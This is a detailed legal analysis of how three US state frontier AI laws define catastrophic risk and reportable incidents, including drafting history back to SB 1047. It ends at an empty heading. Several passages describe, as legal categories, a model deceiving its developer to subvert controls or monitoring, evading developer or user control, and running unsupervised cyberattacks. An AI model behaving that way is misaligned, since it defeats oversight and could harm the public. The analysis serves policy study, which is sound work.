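# Casualty and damage thresholds in US state frontier AI laws

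## What do the California, New York and Illinois laws require, and why does their definition of catastrophic risk matter?

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) were the first three US states to enact laws on the safety of frontier AI models, the largest general-purpose systems that companies train. The laws require developers to publish how they handle certain dangers, follow what they publish, and report serious incidents to the state. None of them makes developers wait for state approval of a model.

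Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk". The laws define this roughly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things. A developer's duties for a particular danger therefore depend largely on whether it meets this definition.

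### The three laws and whom they cover

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill. Most of its provisions took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

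State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. An amending bill, S. 8828, then replaced the core of the law with text much closer to California's. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

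Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Senator Mary Edly-Allen had introduced a bill of the same name, SB 3312, that February, and its synopsis already included the framework and incident-reporting duties (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). At the signing, Pritzker said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" (WTTW, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026).

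The three states use the same computing and revenue thresholds to determine which developers their laws cover. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have the heavier duties, so a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could train a model above the computing threshold without having to publish a safety framework. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, a condition that almost any model sold nationwide would meet. It also exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

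Lawyers differ on how well the three laws fit together. Levi and colleagues see the Illinois act as an addition to a patchwork of state rules, while the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. There is little room for dispute about the definition of catastrophic risk, because its operative words are almost identical in all three laws. The laws differ in their dates, agencies, audits and penalties.

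| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 (most provisions) | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
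| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### What developers must do

The central duty of a large frontier developer is to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the enacted text, defines the framework in terms of catastrophic risk, as the protocols a company uses to manage, assess and mitigate such risks. The framework must address ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce the risk, how it uses outside assessors,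 and how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine a model's outputs. The company chooses its own capability thresholds, which are separate from the 50 casualties and $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far third-party evaluators were involved. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that companies often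 publish with a model.

Some risks arise before release, when staff use a model inside the company or let it run with wide permissions. Large frontier developers must therefore send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California, the developer can set a different schedule by notifying the state agency in writing, while in New York and Illinois the agency must agree to it.

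Illinois's duty to publish a framework starts in 2028, a year after the act takes effect. But the risk summaries in a transparency report cover assessments that a developer conducted under its framework, so in 2027 there would seem to be little for them to summarize under Illinois law alone. This probably matters little in practice, since the same companies will have to publish frameworks under the California and New York laws.

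Incident reporting depends on the definition only in part. All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident", and the term has four forms. Two refer back to catastrophic risk:

- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its own developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

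The other two contain no casualty figure or dollar amount, and a single injured person is enough:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.

California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and the developer must then alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the public will see anonymised, aggregated information in annual state reports, due from 2027 in California, 2028 in New York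 and 2029 in Illinois.

The laws also prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they comply with their frameworks. A statement does not violate the ban if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

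California and Illinois protect "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not silence or punish them for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Both laws require large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee monthly on the investigation, although Davis Wright Tremaine counts the channel as an Illinois improvement on California's SB 53. California's section is in some ways stronger, because a court may award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. Also, once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for other reasons. The California section also applies its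 definition of catastrophic risk to all foundation models, including those below the 10^26 line, though the employer must still be a frontier developer.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the only one of the three laws that requires audits. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor, who has access to unredacted documents, reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Because those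 duties concern catastrophic risk, the auditor has no mandate to look for other kinds of danger.

### Penalties

Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties in California and Illinois. The Attorney General also enforces these duties in New York. The New York and Illinois laws don't give injured people a right to sue under them. Violations include failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. In Illinois, failing to have an audit done is also a violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

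These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clauses do not cover them if they fail to do so.

New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. A developer that operates without a current statement can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. This registration duty applies regardless of the risks the company's models pose.

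### What happens outside the definition

Suppose a developer discovers that its model often gives dangerous medical advice, harming users one at a time. Unless the danger fits the definition of catastrophic risk, these laws do not require the developer to assess it, cover it in the framework, or summarise it in a transparency report. An Illinois auditor would have no reason to ask about it. If the company misled the public about the problem, the specific ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would not apply. A safety employee who reported the problem would need to point to a violation of the act or rely on general whistleblower law.

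The company could still discuss such a danger in its framework. But it is doubtful that a state could penalise it for breaking any promise it made there about that danger, because the laws define a framework as covering only protocols for catastrophic risk.

Developers still have a few duties. They must give the basic facts about the model in the transparency report, cover the security of unreleased weights in the framework, and report the two types of incident that have no scale threshold.

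Each of the three acts adds its duties to those under other law and preserves existing rights and remedies. Negligence claims and consumer-protection law, for instance, still apply wherever they did before, but they mostly operate after someone has been hurt or deceived. The three acts are meant to make a company look for dangers in advance and show how it did so, but they impose no such duty for dangers outside their definition of catastrophic risk.

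### The position in December 2026

No federal statute has displaced the three laws. Keith (2026), reporting on December 2 in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes states as legislating without a comprehensive federal law. California's act is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027.

Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called preemption, but Congress has not so far used it against state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025 then directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for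 certain federal broadband funds. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told a Utah senate leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill with the same 10^26 threshold, and the bill died.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would impliedly preempt some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it was still unclear in late November whether the task force or the commission's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress acts. The suits it describes, by the Justice Department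 and Elon Musk's company xAI, concerned Colorado's broader AI Act, which the state rewrote before any court ruled.

A bill in Congress is the more direct threat, because it addresses the same subjects as the state laws. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's aims as uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk. According to Broadband Breakfast, Section 9(b) would stop states from placing "new substantive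 obligations" on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Those obligations are most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 impose, although the word "new" may leave room to argue about whether the section affects laws already enacted.

Trahan has since changed course, releasing an outline on November 19 that turns the clause into "floor preemption", under which a state law more protective than the federal one would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Obernolte has not signed on and that Trahan may proceed without him. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which makes a full override of the state laws less likely than it looked in the summer. But even some defenders of state regulation would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Doug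 Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, argued for this division before the panel Keith covered, with states keeping authority over matters such as deepfakes and children's online safety.

The three acts already allow for federal rules. SB 53 expressly does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. In California and New York, the state agency may designate an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting, which developers may then follow instead of the state's. Illinois allows this substitution for its whole act, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

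## Does passing 50 casualties or $1 billion make a harm catastrophic under these laws?

No, a harm that passes either threshold must also meet several other conditions in the definition. An AI-related disaster that kills 500 people can therefore fall outside all three laws.

### The definition, part by part

All three acts define catastrophic risk in one long sentence and then list the exclusions. The wording in New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) matches California's and Illinois's except in how it writes the numbers. A risk has to meet all six of these conditions:

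1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. The developer's own activity (developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model) would materially contribute to the harm.
3. The harm would be large enough: over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion.
4. The harm would arise from a single incident.
5. In that incident, a frontier model would do at least one thing on the conduct list.
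6. No exclusion applies.

The definition leaves a choice in only two places. Either casualties or property damage can make the harm large enough, and any one item on the conduct list will do. The list has three items:

- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
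- evading the control of its developer or user.

The list is closed, because the acts introduce it with "any of the following" rather than "such as" or "including", and they have no catch-all clause for unlisted conduct of similar gravity. California's act requires courts to construe it liberally, and its findings mention catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", according to AGORA's copy. A court might rely on those passages to read "cyberattack" broadly, but could hardly use them to add a fourth item to the list.

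Help with weapons counts even when a person asks for every step of it, but cyberattacks and crimes count only when the model acts without meaningful supervision. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal think tank Institute for Law & AI, concludes that the law does not cover an attack, murder or theft that a human directs, "no matter how large the scale". That seems right for a hacker who steers the model throughout. It is less clear for someone who types one instruction and leaves the model running for a week, since the instruction alone may not be meaningful supervision.

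The first exclusion covers information that a model outputs if the public can already get it in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the general-purpose kind of AI model that includes frontier models. Without that qualification, each developer could cite its competitors' chatbots as the public source, and dangerous instructions would stop counting once two companies' models gave them out.

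The exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government would cover, for example, a lawful military operation that used a frontier model. It does not cover state or foreign governments.

The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. It does little beyond restating the requirement of a material contribution, though it may reassure developers whose models are small components of other companies' products. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* adds that nothing in the act stops a large frontier developer from arguing that another person or factor may be responsible for a harm. This doesn't change the definition, because a terrorist and a model can both contribute materially to the same attack.

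Under a separate provision in each act, a loss in the value of equity is not property damage, so a fall in share prices does not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

### One case, changed a fact at a time

Suppose a company tests a frontier model before release and finds that it can guide someone with basic chemistry training through making a nerve agent, including how to recover when a step fails. Suppose also that the only plausible attack would release the agent in one small theatre, killing or seriously injuring all 51 people inside. Real forecasts are never this exact, but the example shows where the thresholds are.

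The company has found a catastrophic risk. The risk is foreseeable, because the company's own tests revealed it, and material if there is a real prospect that someone would attempt the attack. Releasing the model would contribute materially, since the attacker could not have made the chemical agent without it. The attack hurts 51 people, one more than 50, in one release of the agent on one evening, which is a single incident on any reading. The model gives expert-level assistance with a chemical weapon, which is on the conduct list. The instructions are not publicly available, the federal government has no part in the attack, and no other software is involved.

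Each row below changes one fact in that case, except where it says that it continues the row above.

| Changed fact | Catastrophic risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The theatre holds 50 people | No | The laws require more than 50 |
| A public website has substantially similar instructions | No | The exclusion for public information applies |
| Only another company's chatbot has them | Yes | A foundation model does not count as a public source |
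| The model helps with an ordinary bomb instead of a nerve agent | No | Conventional explosives are not on the conduct list |
| Instead of advising anyone, the model hacks a chemical plant unsupervised, and the gas reaches the same 51 people | Yes | This is an unsupervised cyberattack |
| Continuing the row above: a hacker supervises the model throughout | No | The cyberattack now has meaningful human supervision |
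| Continuing the row above: the model slips out of the hacker's control and carries on | Yes | The model evades the control of its user |

If the weapon were a bomb, the law would not cover the case, even if the harm to the victims were the same and the theatre held 5,000 people. The laws do not define "chemical weapon", but the term ordinarily refers to toxic chemicals, not explosives. The bomb case also does not fit the item on unsupervised crimes, at least on the Institute for Law & AI's reading, because a person is directing the model.

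Adding a human supervisor to the original nerve-agent case would not change whether the harm counts as catastrophic, because the weapons item has no condition about supervision. In the chemical-plant case, the answer depends on whether a human supervised the model. This is strange if the aim is to protect the public from large attacks, because a skilled hacker working with a model may well be more dangerous than a model on its own. It makes more sense if legislators wanted the law to focus on autonomous systems and leave human criminals to criminal law.

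The difference between 50 and 51 casualties will seldom decide a real case. The definition concerns a risk, which a developer must judge in advance, and an attacker who could poison a 50-seat theatre could usually find a larger one. The number matters mainly when something physical limits the harm, such as the capacity of a vehicle. The Institute for Law & AI worries that a risk of 49 deaths falls below the threshold (as does a risk of exactly 50), and that employees will hesitate to report dangers whose size they cannot calculate. The concern about employees is fair, but the same uncertainty also makes it hard for a company to show that a serious weapons capability could never hurt more than 50 people.

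The scope of the exclusion for public information depends on what "substantially similar form" means. Most of the individual facts in a weapons recipe are probably somewhere in the scientific literature. If that were enough for the exclusion to apply, it would remove much of what the weapons item covers. But a model that collects scattered facts, puts them in order and corrects a user's mistakes provides help that the literature does not. The word "form" supports a narrower reading, as does the weapons item's reference to assistance, which is more than information.

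### Terms that the laws leave undefined

The acts define "property", "deploy" and "model weight", but not several of the words on which a case is more likely to depend.

"Serious injury" could mean only grave physical harm, or it could also include lasting psychiatric harm. Elsewhere the acts use "bodily injury" for some reportable incidents and "serious physical injury" for the 24-hour emergency alert. A court may infer that "serious injury" is broader because it omits "bodily" and "physical", or it may decide that the drafters were inconsistent.

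An "incident" could mean one event at one time and place, or a whole campaign with a common cause. If a model's malicious program spread through a thousand hospitals over a month, that could count as a thousand incidents under the first reading but only one under the second.

A narrow reading of "cyberattack" would cover only break-ins that damage or disable computers, while a wider one would also cover stealing passwords or flooding a website with traffic. It is also unclear whether a cyberattack must be a crime. The acts require that the other conduct "would constitute the crime of" murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, but "cyberattack" comes before that phrase and is not limited by it. The state may therefore not have to show the kind of intent that a prosecutor would need, although "attack" itself suggests some hostile purpose. Whether intent is required matters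 a good deal when the harm is accidental.

"Expert-level assistance" might mean help of expert quality, or help that lets an amateur do what an expert can. A model that gives a professional chemist a useful answer no beginner could follow provides the first kind. Walking a beginner through a procedure that a professional would find elementary is the second kind, and arguably the more dangerous.

The phrase "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" is hard to apply when the developer and the user want different things. A model that refuses a user's order to build a weapon is literally evading that user's control, but it is doing what the developer intended. A sensible reading would require the model to evade control that someone was entitled to exercise, though it is then doubtful that the hacker in the table would count as a user.

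The acts also set no probability at which a risk becomes "material". A one-in-a-thousand chance might be material for a mass poisoning but not for a minor loss.

*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, published in Tech Policy Press, calls the standard "difficult to prove, arbitrary and ambiguous" and asks whether it would apply to human error or a design vulnerability. The wording partly answers this. The standard depends on what the model does, not why, so a design flaw in the model can create a catastrophic risk if it leads to listed conduct, such as evading control. An engineer's mistake that leads to a large harm without any listed conduct does not meet the standard.

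Large frontier developers will usually choose among these readings first, because they write their own frameworks and carry out their own assessments. A developer that defines "cyberattack" narrowly but reasonably will assess fewer dangers, and the public may see the consequences only if the developer explains its interpretation.

### Where the catch-all reading comes from

Many people know the definition only from summaries, and some of these change its structure. *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, from the data policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives four bullet points joined by "or": a model could contribute to the casualties or the damage, help with a weapon, commit a crime or cyberattack without human intervention, or evade control. The summary *SB 53*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school, lists the same four alternatives.

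The enacted laws connect the harm to the conduct with the words "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following". The bullet points replace that connection with "or", which makes the four bullets alternatives. Read that way, any foreseeable and material risk of 51 casualties from a frontier model would be catastrophic, however the harm came about. The other three bullets would also be too broad, because they would have no minimum level of harm. A model that escaped its developer's control for a minute and hurt nobody would pose a catastrophic risk.

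Both summaries also give the casualty figure as 50 or more, but the laws require more than 50. This error is minor compared with the change in structure.

Other summaries encourage the same reading. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a client note from the law firm Goodwin, states that the definition "includes scenarios such as" weapons assistance, cyberattacks and evasion of control, which makes the closed list look like examples of a wider class. Capitol News Illinois (2026) omits the list and gives the property threshold as $1 million instead of $1 billion.

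Legislative staff used the shorthand too. The synopsis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", without mentioning serious injuries or the conduct list. The full definition appears two pages later, but someone who read only the synopsis could reasonably conclude that only the size of the harm mattered.

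The accurate summaries are as short as the inaccurate ones. The law firm notes from Mayer Brown (2025) and Latham & Watkins (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*) both keep the words that tie the harm to an incident and the incident to the list. Davis Wright Tremaine also keeps them but includes "fraud" among the listed crimes, while the acts mention only theft by false pretense, which is one kind of fraud.

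One grammatical argument supports a partial catch-all. In the statutory sentence, "arising from a single incident" comes directly after "property" with no comma, as it does in the legal database Counsel Stack's copy of California's codified section. Courts sometimes apply a qualifying phrase only to the words just before it, a guideline called the last-antecedent rule. On that reading, the single-incident rule and the conduct list would limit only property damage, and any foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties would be catastrophic.

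This argument is weak, though a lawyer might still try it. The conduct list includes murder and assault, which would be odd if it applied only to property damage. It would also be surprising if legislators had attached such a detailed list to dollar losses but set no condition on deaths except their number. Davis Wright Tremaine's paraphrase puts a comma before "arising", which makes the phrase apply to both kinds of harm, and the Institute for Law & AI applies the single-incident rule to deaths without discussing an alternative.

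### When one injury is enough

The four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report need very different amounts of harm:

| Event | Least harm that makes it reportable | Does it depend on the definition of catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals model weights without authority | One resulting death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Probably more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Yes |
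| Loss of control of a frontier model | One resulting death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | None | Yes: the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

For incidents involving model weights or loss of control, the injury need not be serious or come from conduct on the list. If a thief used a stolen model to plan an ordinary bombing that injured one person, the developer would have to report the incident, even though helping with an ordinary bomb is not on the list.

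If someone steals the complete weights of a frontier model and nobody gets hurt, the developer has no critical safety incident to report under these definitions. The thief may use the model to injure someone months later, which would create an incident, but by then the developer may have no way to know that its model was involved.

The entry for a materialised catastrophic risk includes "probably" because the acts refer only to "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which can be read in two ways. If the nerve agent attack happened but injured only 20 people because the others escaped, the risk would not have materialised on the stricter reading, because it was a risk of more than 50 casualties. On the looser reading, it would have materialised because the feared attack took place, and any harm from the attack would count. The stricter reading fits the definition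 better, but the result is awkward because the developer would have to report a runaway model that broke one person's wrist but not a model that helped with a chemical attack that injured 20 people.

Under the enacted text of California's SB 53, loss of control of a model is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says that injury or major property damage is enough. If a developer lost control of a model and it destroyed $500 million of data but hurt nobody, the incident would not be reportable on that ground. A $2 billion loss could be reportable as a materialised catastrophic risk, but only if it met the rest of that definition.

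San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* says that three of the four kinds of incident require an injury or death to have occurred already. This is nearly right, but a catastrophic risk can also materialise as property damage alone. The article describes the remaining kind as a whistleblower's accurate prediction of a mass-casualty event or extreme financial damage, but the enacted text requires a model to have deceived its developer. An employee's prediction is not a critical safety incident, even if it is accurate. The emphasis on harm that has already happened was deliberate, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists it among the amendments that responded to the bill's opponents.

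The duty to report an incident that injures one person does not make that incident a catastrophic risk. However, a large frontier developer's framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, which include a loss of control that injures a single person. The company therefore needs some procedure for recognising such events, even if it never had to assess the danger beforehand.

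### Stolen weights in California's Labor Code

SB 53's whistleblower section, in California's Labor Code, has its own definitions, and its definition of a critical safety incident is slightly wider than the one in the rest of the law. It includes unauthorised access to model weights that results in death, bodily injury, "or damage to, or loss of, property", with no minimum sum. The codified version on the legal website FindLaw has the same wording, so this is not a mistake in AGORA's copy.

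The wider wording affects whom the whistleblower section protects, because protection depends on whether an employee's job concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. If a theft of model weights that causes any property loss is such an incident, a security engineer who guards the weights has a good claim to be covered. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that a broad interpretation could include any employee with some responsibility for information security, although a narrower one would protect only members of a company's safety team. The wider wording does not add to what a company must report to the state, because the reporting duty uses the definition in the Business and Professions Code.

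It is less clear whether the theft of weights can itself be the property loss, even if the weights are valuable. A thief who copies them leaves the developer with the original, and the words "results in" suggest that the loss must be a consequence of the theft.

Although the engineer is covered, this section protects reports of only some thefts. If a theft cost the company $100,000 and endangered nobody, the section would protect a report of it only if the theft revealed a violation of SB 53, such as a failure to follow the security measures in the company's framework.

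The Illinois act, by contrast, uses one set of definitions throughout, so unauthorised access to weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, both for incident reports and for deciding which employees are covered.

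## How did the wording change between 2024 and 2026?

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators cut the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 and narrowed most other parts of the definition. They dropped a residual clause (a provision for harms the law does not name), shortened the list of crimes and limited the definition to single incidents. The committee papers include reasons for some of these changes, but not for the new casualty figure or the loss of the residual clause.

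The last row of the table covers all three enacted laws.

| Version | Scale threshold | Conduct list | Can separate events be added together? | Residual clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Mass casualties for weapons; $500 million for the other two items | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; autonomous conduct that would be criminal | No limit in the committee's summary | "Other comparably severe threats" |
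| SB 1047, passed August 2024 | Mass casualties for weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million for the other two items | The same weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; lightly supervised conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Yes for a "series of cyberattacks"; no stated limit otherwise | "Other grave harms" of comparable severity |
| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in "rights in money or property" | The same weapons; unsupervised conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | No stated limit | None |
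| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | More than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in "rights in money or property" | Expert-level help with the same weapons; conducting or assisting a cyberattack; lightly supervised extortion, theft, or serious or violent felony; evading control | Yes, within a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | None |
| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025; amended RAISE Act, March 2026; SB 315, July 2026 | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Expert-level help with the same weapons; unsupervised cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; evading control | Only within a "single incident" | None |

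### SB 1047 and its catch-all

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Wiener's first frontier AI bill, in 2024. The bill's central term was "critical harm". Developers would have had to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and could not have released a model that posed one. A vague phrase in the definition could therefore have kept a product off the market, whereas similar vagueness in SB 53 mainly affects what a company must assess and disclose.

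An early version of SB 1047, the March 20 text, used a different term, "hazardous capability". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), this meant a model's ability to enable certain harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. The harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, $500 million of damage from a model's autonomous criminal conduct, and other comparably severe threats.

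The version that both houses passed in August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), changed this in both directions:

- Mass casualties now counted for cyberattacks and crimes too, which widened the definition. In March, a cyberattack that killed many people but did little damage could have qualified only under the residual clause.
- The crime item went from "autonomously" to "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", also a widening.
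- The crime had to be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. That narrowed the item by leaving out offences of ordinary carelessness and those that need no guilty state of mind.
- For cyberattacks, the model had to carry out the attack or give "precise instructions" for it, so vaguer help no longer counted.

The August text did not define "mass casualties", so it was unclear whether 60 deaths would be enough. The later bills resolved this by specifying numbers. The August text did adjust its $500 million damage threshold for inflation every year from 2026, unlike the original RAISE Act and the July 2025 text of SB 53.

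The residual clause, the last in the definition, covered "other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity". The model still had to cause or materially enable the harm, and the exclusions still applied, but the clause added no condition about what the model did. It required only that the harm be severe enough and connected to public safety. A bombing planned with a model's help could have qualified if it killed enough people, even though conventional explosives were not on the list.

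A developer might have answered that, under a common rule of interpretation, a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things similar to those listed. That argument would have been difficult to make here because the clause defined similarity by severity.

Treating the casualty and damage thresholds as a catch-all was roughly right under SB 1047. Some people who misread the later laws this way may be remembering that bill, though this is a guess.

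The bill's drafters may have wanted such a clause to cover new kinds of danger that they could not yet name. The bill's findings refer to "novel threats to public safety and security" and give weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons as examples.

In the long passages of Newsom's veto message that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He didn't criticise the list of harms, the $500 million figure or the residual clause, so the message doesn't explain why that clause disappeared.

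When Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025, the bill did not include the residual clause from its predecessor, SB 1047, and no later version added one. This omission probably narrowed coverage more than any other change, because only that clause covered conduct the bill did not list. The committee called SB 53 narrower than SB 1047 but did not explain why the clause was left out.

The committee's analysis does cite some advice that fits a closed list of new capabilities better than a catch-all clause about severity. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and policy experts. In its June 2025 report, the group advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. But the committee used this advice to justify the items on the list, and did not discuss whether the list should be closed.

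### New York's first version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a few weeks before SB 53 was expanded into a full safety bill. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) kept the term "critical harm" but replaced "mass casualties" with the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. Its property damage threshold was $1 billion, double SB 1047's, and it had no residual clause. The text contains no findings or statement of purpose that would explain these choices.

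It listed only two kinds of conduct. The first was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was conduct by a model, without meaningful human intervention, that would, if committed by a person, be a crime under the penal law requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The second kind was broad enough to cover manslaughter, arson and reckless damage to property as well as murder and theft. Because it included recklessness, it could also have covered some accidents.

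The list had no separate item for cyberattacks, but New York's penal law includes computer crimes, so a serious unsupervised attack would usually have qualified. The list also did not include a model's escape from human control. Developers had to test for it, but harm from an escaped model counted only if it came about through a weapon or a crime.

The act also did not require a single incident, so harm from many separate events could still have met the definition.

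In one respect, this broad text was stricter than the later laws. When another person inflicted the harm, it counted against the developer only if three things were true:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
- the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities;
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

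Under the third condition, a developer that had done everything reasonable to stop its model from helping a terrorist with weapons could have argued that the resulting deaths were not a critical harm. Under the enacted California definition, good safeguards help the developer only if they make the risk too small or too remote to be foreseeable and material.

### SB 53 in July 2025

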